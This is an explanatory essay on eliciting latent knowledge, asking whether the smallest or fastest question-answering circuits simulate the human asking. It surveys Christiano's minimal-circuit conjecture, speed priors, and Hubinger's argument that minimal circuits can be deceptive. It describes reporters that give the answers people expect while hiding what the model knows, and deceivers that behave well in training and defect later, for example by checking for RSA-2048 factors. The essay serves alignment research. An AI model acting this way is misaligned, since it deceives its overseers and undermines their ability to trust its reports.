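# Do the smallest or fastest question-answering circuits simulate the person asking?

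## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that learns to answer questions from human-written answers can fit its training data in at least two ways. It can report the information its internal state holds about the world, or it can predict what a person would have answered. The two methods give different answers only where people would be mistaken. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, call the task of getting a system to report its own information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). One family of proposals is to choose the smallest network that answers the training questions well, or the one that computes least, in the hope that reporting takes a smaller network or less computation than predicting a person. Whether this hope is sound depends on what small and fast networks contain, in particular whether they must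 contain a model of the person asking.

### A diamond, a camera and a thief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the standard example. An AI system operates the many locks and devices of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owner watches the room through a camera. The system contains a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will record next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches over action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a person. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and a few of those may end with the diamond gone even though the video looks good. A thief might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens or swap the diamond for a convincing fake.

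The predictor has to represent a faked screen somewhere in its internal state to forecast the picture on it, so that state already contains the information the owner lacks. Christiano and colleagues consider extracting this information with a reporter, an added part of the network that takes a question and the predictor's internal state and produces an answer. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

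The difficulty is that nobody can reliably label cases that fool people, so the training set has to consist of easier ones. In the simplest version, a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is obvious on the video. A person called the labeler watches the video and answers questions, and those answers serve as the training labels. In this version the labeler is also the questioner, the person who later asks the system questions.

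Two different reporters fit such labels perfectly. The honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", converts the predictor's internal state into the labeler's terms. Suppose the labeler thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor's state records what occupies each point in space. The honest reporter finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which of the labeler's categories covers it. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what the labeler would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

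Some notation makes the difference exact. The forum post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an idealised person who has a probability distribution P over possible histories s of the world, and a rule O that gives the observations each history would produce. After observing ω, this person answers a question q with

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

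To evaluate this expression, one updates the distribution on the observations and then reads the answer off the result. The human simulator does this with the predicted video in place of ω. The honest reporter applies the same function Answer to another distribution, T(z), where z is the predictor's internal state and T translates it into the person's terms. If a training video shows a robber carrying the diamond out of the door, both distributions put nearly all their weight on histories in which the diamond is gone, and both reporters answer "no". If the picture is a perfect fake, the human simulator's distribution concentrates on histories with an untouched diamond, while T(z) concentrates on histories with a screen and a theft.

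Human-style inference cannot close this gap, however skilled it is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, gives an example of two worlds that produce the same video, one with the diamond in place and one without. A reporter that uses only what the labeler can see must give the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one.

If the training labels contain no errors, the two reporters have the same training loss, the measure of mismatch between answers and labels that training is designed to reduce. The data then give no reason to expect one reporter over the other. Christiano and colleagues found it unclear which one would result from gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method for adjusting a network's parameters.

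"Honest" describes where an answer comes from and implies nothing about motives. An honest answer can still be false. If the thief's trick also leads the predictor to the wrong answer, the honest reporter passes on that mistake. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to plain failures, in which the question concerns a concrete fact that the labeler understands, the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and the predictor's state contains the right answer. This restriction includes questions such as whether the diamond has left the room, but excludes questions such as whether an object that a machine has assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

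### Imitation without a model of the labeler

A network can also reproduce the labeler's answers through shortcuts, without running any model of the labeler's reasoning. This report calls that compiled imitation. Suppose that in every training video the labeler answers "yes" when something sparkles on the pedestal and the picture shows no sign of interference. A network could hard-wire that rule. When the thief puts up the screen, the pedestal in the picture sparkles, and the rule gives "yes", which is just as false as the human simulator's answer.

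Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules, allows a more precise comparison. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the predictor's state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The people in this world see only counts of live cells in 1,000-by-1,000 blocks, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object. One kind, labelled D, has size five and moves diagonally. A questioner asks for the probability that a D is at a certain place at a certain time.

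The honest reporter looks up the cell pattern that makes up a D, checks each of the predictor's histories for that pattern at the given place and time, and adds up the probability of the histories that contain it. The human simulator computes the counts that people would see in each history, runs their inference from counts to objects, and adds up the probability they would assign to a D there. A compiled imitation might contain only a rule that treats a difference of five drifting across the counts as a D. It needs neither the cell pattern nor the people's beliefs about how objects behave.

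For the vault example, the table gives the answers to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" The training set is assumed to cover the first three situations, so the compiled shortcuts handle them correctly.

| What happened | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Compiled imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched, picture genuine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
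| Thief puts up a fake screen, which rips on camera | No | No | No |
| Thief puts up a fake screen that nobody could detect | No | Yes | Yes |

Compiled imitation makes it necessary to ask separately whether a small or fast network contains a model of the questioner and whether it answers honestly. A penalty on computation could well remove the simulation but keep the labeler's mistakes, because looking up stored facts about how people answer can be faster than running a model of a person. These shortcuts are also risky because they match the labeler only as far as the training cases reach, and beyond that they may agree with neither the labeler nor the truth.

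Failing to find a human model inside a reporter is also weak evidence that the reporter is honest, because the model may be scrambled. Some entrants in the prize contest proposed penalising any reporter whose inner workings would help someone predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center responded with a human simulator deliberately scrambled so that it gives the same answers, but nobody can adapt its parts to any other prediction task. The penalty therefore doesn't apply to it. If simulating the labeler takes far fewer resources than translating the predictor's state, even the scrambled simulator can take fewer resources than the translator.

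### Size, depth, running time and description length

"Smallest" and "fastest" have several meanings, and the arguments about reporters depend on which is meant. Much of the discussion concerns circuits. In his 2018 post *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked about the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem. He conjectured that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid deceptive models, which do well in training for reasons that later stop applying.

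A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops that computes a fixed function. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A minimal circuit for a task has the fewest gates that can perform it to a stated accuracy. For example, a circuit might have to tell whether an odd number of four sensors read 1, where each sensor reads 0 or 1. It can do this with three exclusive-or gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. In a chain, the first gate compares sensors one and two, the second combines the result with sensor three, and the third combines that result with sensor four. This circuit has size three and depth three. In a tree, one gate compares sensors one and two, another compares sensors three and four, and the third compares the two results. The tree also has size three, but its depth is two.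 Both circuits are minimal for performing the task without error, because two gates with two inputs each could take in at most three sensors.

Every gate in a circuit runs on every input, so size measures total computation. Depth measures how long the circuit takes on hardware that runs many gates at once. The tree is the same size as the chain but faster, because it has less depth. Writers on this subject who call a reporter fast mostly mean that it uses little total computation.

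Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a thing down. A description of the sensor circuit lists each gate's type and the two wires it reads. There are seven wires, four from the sensors and three from the gates, so three bits identify a wire. Four bits identify one of the 16 possible two-input gates. That makes ten bits per gate and thirty for the circuit. A large circuit with s gates and at most about s inputs has on the order of s wires, so identifying a wire takes about log s bits and the whole list takes about s log s. Without reused parts, a circuit's size determines both the length of its description and the work it does, so penalizing description length is close to penalizing work.

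This link doesn't hold for programs, because they can repeat the same instructions. "Start at 0, and flip the value whenever the next sensor reads 1" solves the odd-number task for four sensors or for four million. Only the running time, the number of steps, grows with the number of sensors. The three rules of the Game of Life fit into a few lines of code, but following a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells through 1,000 generations takes a billion cell updates. A circuit that lays out each update separately needs several gates for every one. A program that tries all the keys of a 128-bit cipher is also short, but no existing computer could finish running it.

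Real neural networks also reuse parts. Christiano noted in *Open question* that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, for example through weight sharing, which uses the same parameters in many places. He therefore thought the question about minimal circuits mattered little in itself, and valued it as a cleaner problem related to harder ones.

### Simplicity priors and speed priors

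A prior gives each candidate a weight before any data arrive. The classic simplicity prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed the machine fair coin flips in place of a program. A program p of |p| bits then turns up with probability 2^(−|p|). The prior weight of an output is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that produce it. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution, and running time has no effect. As a result, no algorithm can compute the prior exactly.

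*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) offered a computable alternative that also penalizes computation time. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the longer text it draws on, postulates that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute, even by the most efficient method, should be inversely proportional to t. It gives a sampling procedure that makes a computation half as likely when it takes twice as long.

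Filan and colleagues add a variant whose weights are easier to read. A program p that runs for t steps contributes 2^(−|p|)/t. The negative base-2 logarithm of that weight is |p| + log t, so one extra bit of length reduces the weight as much as doubling the running time. Schmidhuber's own prior equals, up to a constant factor, a sum of terms 2^(−2|p|)/t, in which an extra bit reduces the weight as much as a fourfold increase in time. Both are called speed priors because they share two properties. First, the outputs that no program can produce within t steps have a total weight of at most the order of 1/t. Second, as an output grows longer, the share of its weight that comes from programs much slower than a known fast one goes to zero.

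Priors that share the name "speed prior" weigh program length against running time differently, and the difference can change which program they favour. Compare a program of 100 bits that runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion) with one of 130 bits that runs for 32 steps and gives the same output. The simplicity prior favours the first by a factor of 2^30, roughly a billion. The variant of Filan and colleagues gives the first a penalty of 140 and the second 135, so it favours the second by a factor of 32. Schmidhuber's prior gives them penalties of about 240 and 265, so it favours the first, as the simplicity prior does. A speed prior in the original sense is therefore still largely a preference for short programs. Writers on alignment use the term more loosely, for any preference for models that need little computation.

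Even with the exchange rate settled, which program is fastest depends on the machine. Checking that a string of length N consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones takes on the order of N log N steps on a one-tape Turing machine, but only on the order of N steps on a two-tape machine.

### Loss plus cost

In training, such a preference takes the form of a regularizer, a penalty added to the loss. For a reporter r with training loss L(r) and cost C(r), the quantity to minimise is

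J(r) = L(r) + λ · C(r),

where the positive number λ sets how much the cost counts. Christiano and colleagues write their proposals as pseudocode of this form, with λ = 0.1 as a placeholder. To penalise complexity they use the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, a rough stand-in for description length. To penalise computation they use the time that the reporter takes to answer. Both penalties fall on the reporter alone, which gets the predictor's finished computation free of charge. The search for a minimal circuit is a stricter version of the same idea: it fixes the accuracy first and then minimises the number of gates.

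H is the honest reporter and S is the human simulator. If every label is correct, L(H) = L(S), and the difference between the two totals is λ · (C(H) − C(S)). The reporter with the smaller C then has the lower total, however small λ is. If the labels contain mistakes that the simulator reproduces and the honest reporter does not, the simulator's loss is lower by some amount δ, and the honest reporter has the lower total only if λ · (C(S) − C(H)) exceeds δ. With λ = 0.1, C(H) = 10 and C(S) = 12, that product is 0.2, so a δ of 0.3 gives the simulator the lower total.

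Size or speed therefore decides between the honest reporter and the human simulator when the labels are perfect, but loss can decide when they are not. Even with perfect labels, the honest reporter must also be smaller or faster than any compiled imitation that fits the same answers.

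## Why the smallest circuit might contain no deceiver

Besides copying the labeler's mistakes, a small reporter could fail in a more hostile way, by containing something with its own aims that answers well in training only because good answers serve those aims. In *Open question*, Christiano called this a "daemon" and described it as a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their effects. It might predict well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive selection. Under other conditions, it might make false predictions that help it at the user's expense. Christiano conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task never contains such a deceiver.

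### Skipping to "yes"

Suppose the smallest circuit for a task contains a deceiver. Some of its gates compute the correct answer, and others compute whether to give it. During training, the second group always outputs "yes". Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give the same training answers with a smaller circuit, so the original wasn't the smallest. The smaller circuit also can't withhold the answer, so it would keep performing after training ends.

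For example, suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to compute a one-bit answer, 200 to compute the decision, and 50 to compute a harmful alternative. Three more gates output the answer if the decision is 1 and the alternative if it is 0, for a total of 1,253. If the decision is 1 on every training input, the first 1,000 gates alone do equally well in training.

This reasoning is valid when a single wire carries the decision. If a gate gives the same output on every training input, one can remove it and build its constant value into the gates it feeds. A smallest circuit therefore has no wire that always carries "perform well" or "this is still training". But the decision could also be spread over many gates whose outputs vary from input to input and also help compute the answer, so that no single gate can be removed.

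Christiano's second reason for the conjecture was that a deceiver that answers well must do the work of finding the answer, so it already contains a smaller circuit that does this work. Jessica Taylor had explored the idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, using the example of an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent simulates an alien civilisation and asks it for a design. The aliens supply a rocket that works but also carries robots programmed to serve the aliens. Taylor found it odd that the agent should get a better rocket by thinking about rocket designers than by thinking about rockets.

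In her formal version, a design is a string of bits. It works if its hash, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the design but hard to control, begins with 100 zeros. It is treacherous if the first bit of the design itself is 1. The aliens know two working strings, one harmless and one treacherous, and they hand over the treacherous one. The agent can check the hash, but finding another working string would take about 2^100 tries, so it accepts. If it could read both strings out of the simulation it is running, it would choose the harmless one. Christiano thought the problem was easier for minimal circuits, because the smallest circuit must be no larger than any circuit that extracts the deceiver's knowledge, whatever the method.

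Taylor noted that her argument could fail if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to learn facts unrelated to those agents. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she concluded that the argument probably holds in some cases but not in general. She expected maximally efficient agents to contain daemons and to use some of their resources to guard against them.

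### Why short programs lack this protection

Christiano was "pretty convinced" that deceivers are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which predicts using the simplicity prior. He attributed this to "too much compute". Replacing a long deliberation with a fixed "yes" reduces the number of steps, but the simplicity prior doesn't depend on that number.

Deliberation can make a program shorter. A program might contain only a very simple goal and a general ability to reason. On each input, it could work out that it is in training, what the trainers want, and that complying would serve its goal. This reasoning might take a billion steps without making the program any longer, whereas writing down what the trainers want would lengthen it. A circuit, however, needs separate gates for each of those steps.

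Since realistic training favours simplicity, a proof about minimal circuits would not make real systems safe. Christiano's aim in *Open question* was theoretical. He wanted a strong argument that alignment is solved, rather than a method that seems to work, and he thought people have unusually good intuitions about minimal circuits. Working on them might yield concepts that carry over to harder cases. He said that finding a deceptive minimal circuit would be "even more interesting" than proving there are none. He also saw value in an argument that explains exactly why deceivers arise and clearly doesn't apply to minimal circuits. Such an argument would remove the known reason for worry without proving that minimal circuits contain no deceivers.

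### Two obstacles to a proof

Proving that the smallest circuit contains no deceiver requires a definition of a deceiver, and Christiano considered the lack of one the most serious difficulty. A reader of his post tried defining a circuit as containing a deceiver if it shows more optimization than the task requires. This definition fails on ordinary prediction tasks. Suppose the task is to guess the moves of a strong chess player who makes a random move 5% of the time. The smallest circuit that guesses well uses no gates to memorise the random moves and always gives the move the player would otherwise have made. It therefore plays better chess than the player, so the definition wrongly classifies it as containing a deceiver.

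Christiano did not expect to find a clean definition first and then prove a theorem about it. He expected any theorem to need the assumption that the problem is "generic", a term that also needs a definition. This assumption would rule out tasks with a goal-directed agent built into them.

The other obstacle is obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can tell how. The most natural proof that the smallest circuit contains no deceiver would give a procedure for turning any circuit that contains one into a smaller circuit for the same task. If cryptography hides the deceiver well enough, no efficient procedure can find the gates that determine whether it performs, so none can do this conversion. Christiano wrote that this rules out most of the obvious strategies.

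An obfuscated deceiver doesn't refute the conjecture, because obfuscating a circuit makes it larger. The obfuscated version is therefore never the smallest circuit, and one can apply the argument about "yes" to the readable original. Christiano gave this as his reason for believing the conjecture. But he did not think a proof could handle obfuscated circuits as a special case, because they are only one example of how tangled the parts of a computation can be.

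A proof could also show that a smaller circuit exists without giving any way to find it, and finding it would be hard in general. According to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the arguments about speed and deception, a fast general method for finding minimal circuits would mean that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, do not exist. Private-key cryptography would then be impossible.

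### Tasks that bring their own agent

Readers of Christiano's post responded with tasks that require the circuit to contain an agent. The simplest is simulating arbitrary computer programs. The input is a string of length 10^100 that describes a Turing machine, and the circuit must output the machine's first 10^100 configurations, which are complete records of its tape and internal state. Some inputs describe a machine that simulates a person, and on those inputs even the smallest circuit simulates that person. The circuit isn't being deceptive, though, because it does exactly what the task requires and the input specified the person.

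In a game, the opponent can be an agent that does deceive. Suppose a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves and then plays the best reply. The opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, so in training it deliberately plays a strategy whose best reply is easy to beat. The player wins in training, but the opponent then switches to a strategy that beats that reply and wins the later games. If predicting the moves requires running the opponent's reasoning, the smallest accurate circuit contains the opponent.

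The counterexample works only in games where no compiled imitation of the opponent is smaller than the opponent's own reasoning. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent could play rock in every training game to invite paper, and play scissors later. A circuit that always outputs "rock" is a compiled imitation that predicts the training games perfectly and contains no opponent.

Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour could be a daemon, and one reader replied with the case closest to question answering. The input is a question and a number n, from 1 up to some limit k, and the circuit must predict what a person says after n steps of thought. One design chains k copies of a circuit that simulates a single step. A selector at the end picks the answer from step n.

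For k = 8 and answers of 100 bits, a straightforward selector needs seven switches for each bit and three gates for each switch, or 2,100 gates. A circuit that always outputs the answer after step eight needs none of these gates. It is still accurate if the person's answer after step eight is the same as after step n. A person who knows n can ensure this by settling on an answer at step n and keeping it. When n is 3, the circuit runs five more steps of that person's thought after the answer is settled. If a question clearly can't have come from the training set, the person can spend those five steps plotting and then change the answer.

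One objection was that a circuit simulating only one step would be even smaller. It would be just as accurate if the person didn't know n and the training set paired every question with every value of n, because the answer after one step would then have to match the answer after eight. It would fail for a person who knows n and keeps improving the answer until step n.

Another objection was that one could save gates by cutting out the part of the person that recognises training questions. This would work if a single wire carried the verdict on whether a question is from training. If the person is a neural network, the parts that recognise training questions may also affect the answers, in ways that look like noise on the training set, so removing them could reduce accuracy.

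A minimal circuit for predicting a person may therefore contain a simulation of that person, with time left over. The example does not show that it must, because both designs simulate thought step by step, and some compiled imitation might be smaller than either. The vault example gives even less reason to think it must, since the honest reporter fits the training labels without predicting the labeler at all.

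The human simulator in the vault can also give a false answer without plotting to deceive. It follows the same procedure before and after training, and it answers "yes" to the fake screen because the labeler would. It doesn't decide whether to perform well, so there is no deliberation to replace with a fixed "yes". Even if Christiano's conjecture were proved, we still wouldn't know whether the smallest reporter is the human simulator or the honest one.

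### Deceivers from the task and deceivers from the search

In all three counterexamples, the agent comes from the task, and the search for a small circuit only preserves it. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* excludes such cases by limiting its version of the conjecture to tasks "that do not require deception to solve". This restriction makes the conjecture more plausible, but predicting human answers already involves a person. If that person would deceive, an accurate prediction may have to include the deception.

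Christiano later asked whether the search for minimal circuits can itself cause deception, or whether the cause is always something else. If it is always something else, a penalty on computation might still be useful for tasks that don't themselves introduce a deceiver. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger described another possible source of deception, a learning process that runs inside the smallest circuit.

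The argument about "yes" has a further gap, because saving computation may favour a misdirected goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want tasty food and friends. Pursuing these directly takes less thought than working out each time what leads to descendants. A minimal circuit that had to match people at leaving descendants might have similar goals because they save computation, and it would keep pursuing them where they no longer lead to descendants.

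Christiano agreed but distinguished two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon pursues a goal that produces good performance in training as a side effect, as wanting food helped people reproduce. A "downstream" daemon performs well as a means to something else, such as its own survival. He thought his argument plausibly covers only downstream daemons. He had usually considered upstream daemons much more likely but much easier to deal with, because developers can test a system in a wide range of situations and see what its goal leads it to do. A downstream daemon is harder to catch because it looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

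### Later defences of speed penalties

Most of the debate took place between 2018 and 2022. Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a history of the alignment field, links to Christiano's post but adds no argument about minimal circuits.

Yonadav Shavit defended a combination of speed and simplicity in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022). He compares three programs that perform equally well in training. All three search for actions that serve a goal, but they store different things.

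| Program | What it stores | Extra work on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deceiver | A goal close to the trainers' | None |
| Fast deceiver | A goal close to the trainers', its own goal, and a test for whether training is over | Running the test |
| Simple deceiver | Only the simplest possible goal | Working out that it must comply, and what the trainers want |

The fast deceiver might test whether its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for any trainer to factor. This program is slightly longer and slower than the non-deceiver, so it loses on both measures. The simple deceiver is shorter than the non-deceiver but slower, so which one wins depends on how many steps count as much as one bit of program length.

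Suppose that the ordinary work takes 2^20 steps, that a non-deceiver needs 500 bits to store a goal close to the trainers', and that a simple deceiver instead needs another 2^30 steps to work out what the trainers want. Filan and colleagues' variant of the speed prior adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The extra steps add only about 10 bits to the deceiver's total, which leaves it about 490 bits below the non-deceiver's. If every 2^20 steps added one bit, the extra steps would add 1,024 bits, and the non-deceiver's total would be 524 bits lower. A speed prior in the original sense may therefore give little protection against deceivers where a penalty proportional to running time would give plenty.

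Shavit expected storing a fact to use fewer resources than rediscovering it for most reasonable exchange rates, because a search has to try several candidates before finding the right one. He found some support in chess programs, where matching a few years of improvement in hand-written search rules takes an exponential increase in computing power. He called the intuition "vague" and asked others to test it.

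He also limited his claim to what a prior favours. The comparison of the three programs doesn't cover the possibility that a model might pick up a bad goal early in training, before it knows that it is in training, and later deceive its trainers to protect that goal. It also doesn't cover systems that carry memory from one task to the next, which could work out their deception once and reuse the result.

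Shavit suggested applying the idea by letting a network make only a few passes over each problem and raising the number until it performs well. This limits the time for each task, but a deceiver could use the time left over on easy tasks to plan. Other defenders of speed penalties therefore prefer to penalize the average computation over all training tasks, so that planning on an easy task is penalized too.

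Circuit size works like a fixed limit because every gate runs on every input, which is why the simulated person had five spare steps on a three-step question. A program, however, can halt after step n, which takes less time on average than running all k steps. A penalty on average running time therefore favours the program that halts, provided that the instruction to halt adds little to its length.

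## How a smallest circuit can still learn a deceiver

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger described how a smallest circuit could run a deceiver that its task doesn't specify. Suppose each input consists of ten labelled photographs and an eleventh that the circuit must label. One input might concern birds and the next X-rays, so no single classifier works for all inputs. The smallest circuit might therefore fit a classifier to the ten examples and apply it to the eleventh photograph. Hubinger calls this meta-learning, because training has produced a circuit that runs a learning algorithm. Even if Christiano's conjecture about smallest circuits holds for the learning algorithm, it may not hold for whatever that algorithm finds.

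Hubinger concludes that if machine learning is the fastest way to solve some set of natural tasks, and if it produces deceptive behaviour on one of them, then there is a single natural task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

### Joining the tasks into one

The proof models each task T as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. This process has states, the actions available in each state, the probability of starting in each state, the probabilities of moving between states after an action, and a reward for each action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward. The statement C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy counts as deceptive if C(π, x) is true for at least one state, even one that almost never occurs in the task.

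Take N tasks, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose expected reward, averaged over the tasks, is at least B. Assume that π_learn searches for a policy and then runs it, and that on one task, T_bad, it finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger combines the N tasks into a single task, T*, as follows:

- T* contains the states of all N tasks and keeps them distinct, so each state belongs to exactly one original task.
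- T* picks one of the tasks with probability 1/N, then picks a starting state with that task's own probabilities.
- Actions, moves and rewards stay as they were, and no move leads from one original task to another.
- The required reward is still B.

Each attempt at T* is then an attempt at one original task picked at random, so

V_T*(π) = (1/N) · (the sum of V_T(π) over the N tasks).

A circuit therefore reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches B on average over the original set. Since the same circuits qualify in both cases, the smallest is also the same, π_learn. It still runs the deceptive policy in states that come from T_bad, so the minimal circuit for T* is deceptive. If several circuits tie for smallest, the same ones tie in both cases.

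A small example has three labelling tasks and a required reward of 0.9. On the third task, the circuit must use ten examples to label bank transfers as honest or fraudulent. Circuit A finds a policy that labels transfers correctly unless the sum is large enough to be worth stealing, and no transfer that large appears in training.

| Sub-task | Chance of starting there | Reward of circuit A (5,000 gates) | Reward of circuit B (4,000 gates) |
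|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X-rays | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bank transfers | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average, and reward on the joined task | | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Circuit B is smaller but fails both the set and the joined task. If no circuit with fewer than 5,000 gates averages 0.9 on the set, none can reach 0.9 on the joined task either. Circuit A is then a smallest circuit for the joined task, although it mislabels large transfers.

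### What the premises have to supply

A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that the proof doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. It needs only a set of tasks whose minimal circuit is deceptive on at least one of them. Since a single task is also a set with one member, the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent: whether a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether a minimal circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the result could be much more general, but replied that the assumptions are plausible because of the story about search, and that he would be less confident of them elsewhere.

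That story depends on the claim that the fastest search need not return the fastest policy. Suppose a search tries n candidate policies. For each one it spends m gates on generating the candidate, f on running it on the examples and l on scoring the result. It then runs the chosen policy on the new case at a cost of f*. The total is

n · (m + f + l) + f*.

With n = 1,000, m = 10, f = 100, l = 5 and f* = 100, this comes to 115,100 gates, of which the chosen policy accounts for less than a thousandth. If trying ten more candidates would find a policy that uses 50 gates instead of 100, the extra search would add 1,150 gates to save 50, so the smallest circuit stops at the slower policy.

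In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argued that a fast search finds whichever algorithms are easiest to reach, and that these are probably simple ones. Selecting strongly for small circuits could therefore produce a circuit whose own search favors short programs, which lack whatever protection against deceivers small circuits have. Hubinger added that the problem may not be limited to speed, since the simplest search algorithm may use a different measure of simplicity from the one used to select it.

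Replacing a deliberation with a fixed "yes" doesn't remove such a deceiver, because no gate is used only to decide whether to comply. The gates that run the found policy also run the bird classifier and the X-ray classifier, so their outputs vary across the training inputs. The harm comes from the policy the learning algorithm finds. The algorithm itself has no hidden aim and just looks for a policy that does the task.

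A circuit needs gates for every step of every candidate it tests, which also limits what the search can find. If a deceiver takes 2^30 steps to work out that it should comply, a search that gives each of 1,000 candidates that much time needs about a trillion gates. A search that allows 100 steps per candidate would never find it. The deceptive policy must therefore finish within the number of steps that a small circuit can give each candidate. Hubinger assumes that a task like T_bad exists but doesn't construct one.

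As partial support for the idea that learning can arise unprompted, Hubinger cited 2019 work in which Ortega and colleagues argue that a predictor of limited capacity can learn to learn even when its data come from a single source. A reader objected that their proof shows only that data from one source can be equivalent to data from several, and does not concern search inside a trained model. Hubinger agreed about the proof but thought the broader point stood, because a learning algorithm is a kind of search. In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Shavit wrote that he did not "fully buy the proof". The step that joins the premises is simple arithmetic, so most of the doubt concerns the premises themselves.

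### Would a smallest circuit search at all?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disputed the first premise. He argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good policy directly, but that the direct policy would be faster if they had it. A preference for speed should remove a search the same way it removes deception, by replacing the computation with its result. If there are several tasks, a program could identify which one it has and then run the best policy for it.

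At the extreme, the circuit is a giant lookup table that stores the right output for every input. In an environment without randomness, the table can be shorter because it can omit states that the best sequence of actions never reaches. With randomness, it may have to be exponentially larger. Shah thought tables built from higher-level concepts might still be enough to avoid deception.

Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm does a constant amount of work on each. He expected the smallest circuit to look like a table when there are few problems, but thought that past some finite number, a table would need a larger circuit than learning would. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped curve or surface. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly stepping downhill. Hubinger doubted that anything could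 beat it on a large enough set of functions, partly because finding an entry in a huge table takes work too.

A penalty on circuit size can favour a learning algorithm over a lookup table even when a penalty on depth favours the table. Suppose the input has 20 bits and the answer has one. A straightforward table has 2^20 entries, about a million, and selects among them with a tree of about a million switches. At three gates per switch, the tree has about three million gates before any simplification. But it has only 20 layers of switches, each two gates deep, so its depth is 40. A learning circuit with 200,000 gates and a depth of 5,000 would be about 16 times smaller than the table but 125 times deeper.

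Ten more input bits make the table about a thousand times larger but add only 20 to its depth. A program that runs for t steps has an equivalent circuit with on the order of t² gates. For 100-bit inputs, a learning program that finishes in well under 2^50 steps therefore gives a smaller circuit than a full table.

A program, unlike a circuit, can store a huge table and read only the entry it needs, so a penalty on running time can also favour tables. Shah at first suggested that running time would be proportional to circuit size on a suitable machine, but later withdrew the point because such a machine would not be typical. Hubinger accepted in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time produces a table that memorizes everything. Such a table runs no search, so it can't learn a deceiver, but it also can't answer questions it hasn't stored.

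Tables aren't always the shallowest option either. To tell whether a number is odd, a circuit only has to read the last bit, whereas the depth of a table grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* proposed counting the time signals take to travel along wires, which would discourage giant tables. The space a signal can reach grows with the cube of the time, so a lookup among n entries takes time at least on the order of n^(1/3).

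Hubinger's reply shows that a complete table is not the smallest circuit once there are enough tasks, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm is. Shah conceded that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics that solve each problem directly. He thought general-purpose optimization of a fixed objective would be very inefficient for any set of inputs with reasonable structure. Shah's heuristics might take fewer gates than either a table or a search, but neither side offered a task that could be used to check this.

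### Putting the labeler's mistakes into the proof

The proof doesn't depend on what C means, so we can replace C with another property. Let C(π, x) be true if, in state x, the circuit answers a question as the labeler would, even though the predictor's state contains the information that this answer is wrong. Hubinger's post doesn't make this substitution, so what follows is an inference from the form of the proof.

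If the smallest adequate circuit for a set of question-answering tasks gives the labeler's mistaken answer in at least one state, then there is also a single task whose smallest adequate circuit gives that mistaken answer. For example, three tasks might ask about the diamond, the locks and the alarms in the vault, and these can be joined into one task. If the smallest circuit for the set answers that the diamond is safe when a perfect fake screen hides the theft, so does the smallest circuit for the joined task.

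The proof gives no reason to believe that such a set exists. One could also let C(π, x) be true if the circuit answers correctly where the labeler would be mistaken. The same proof then shows that honest answers carry over to the joined task. It is therefore no evidence about whether the honest reporter or the human simulator is smaller.

The conclusion is weak in two other ways. A single mistaken answer satisfies the property, so the circuit could be honest everywhere else. The property also concerns only the circuit's answers, so a compiled imitation satisfies it as well as a human simulator does. The proof therefore doesn't imply that the circuit contains a model of the person asking.

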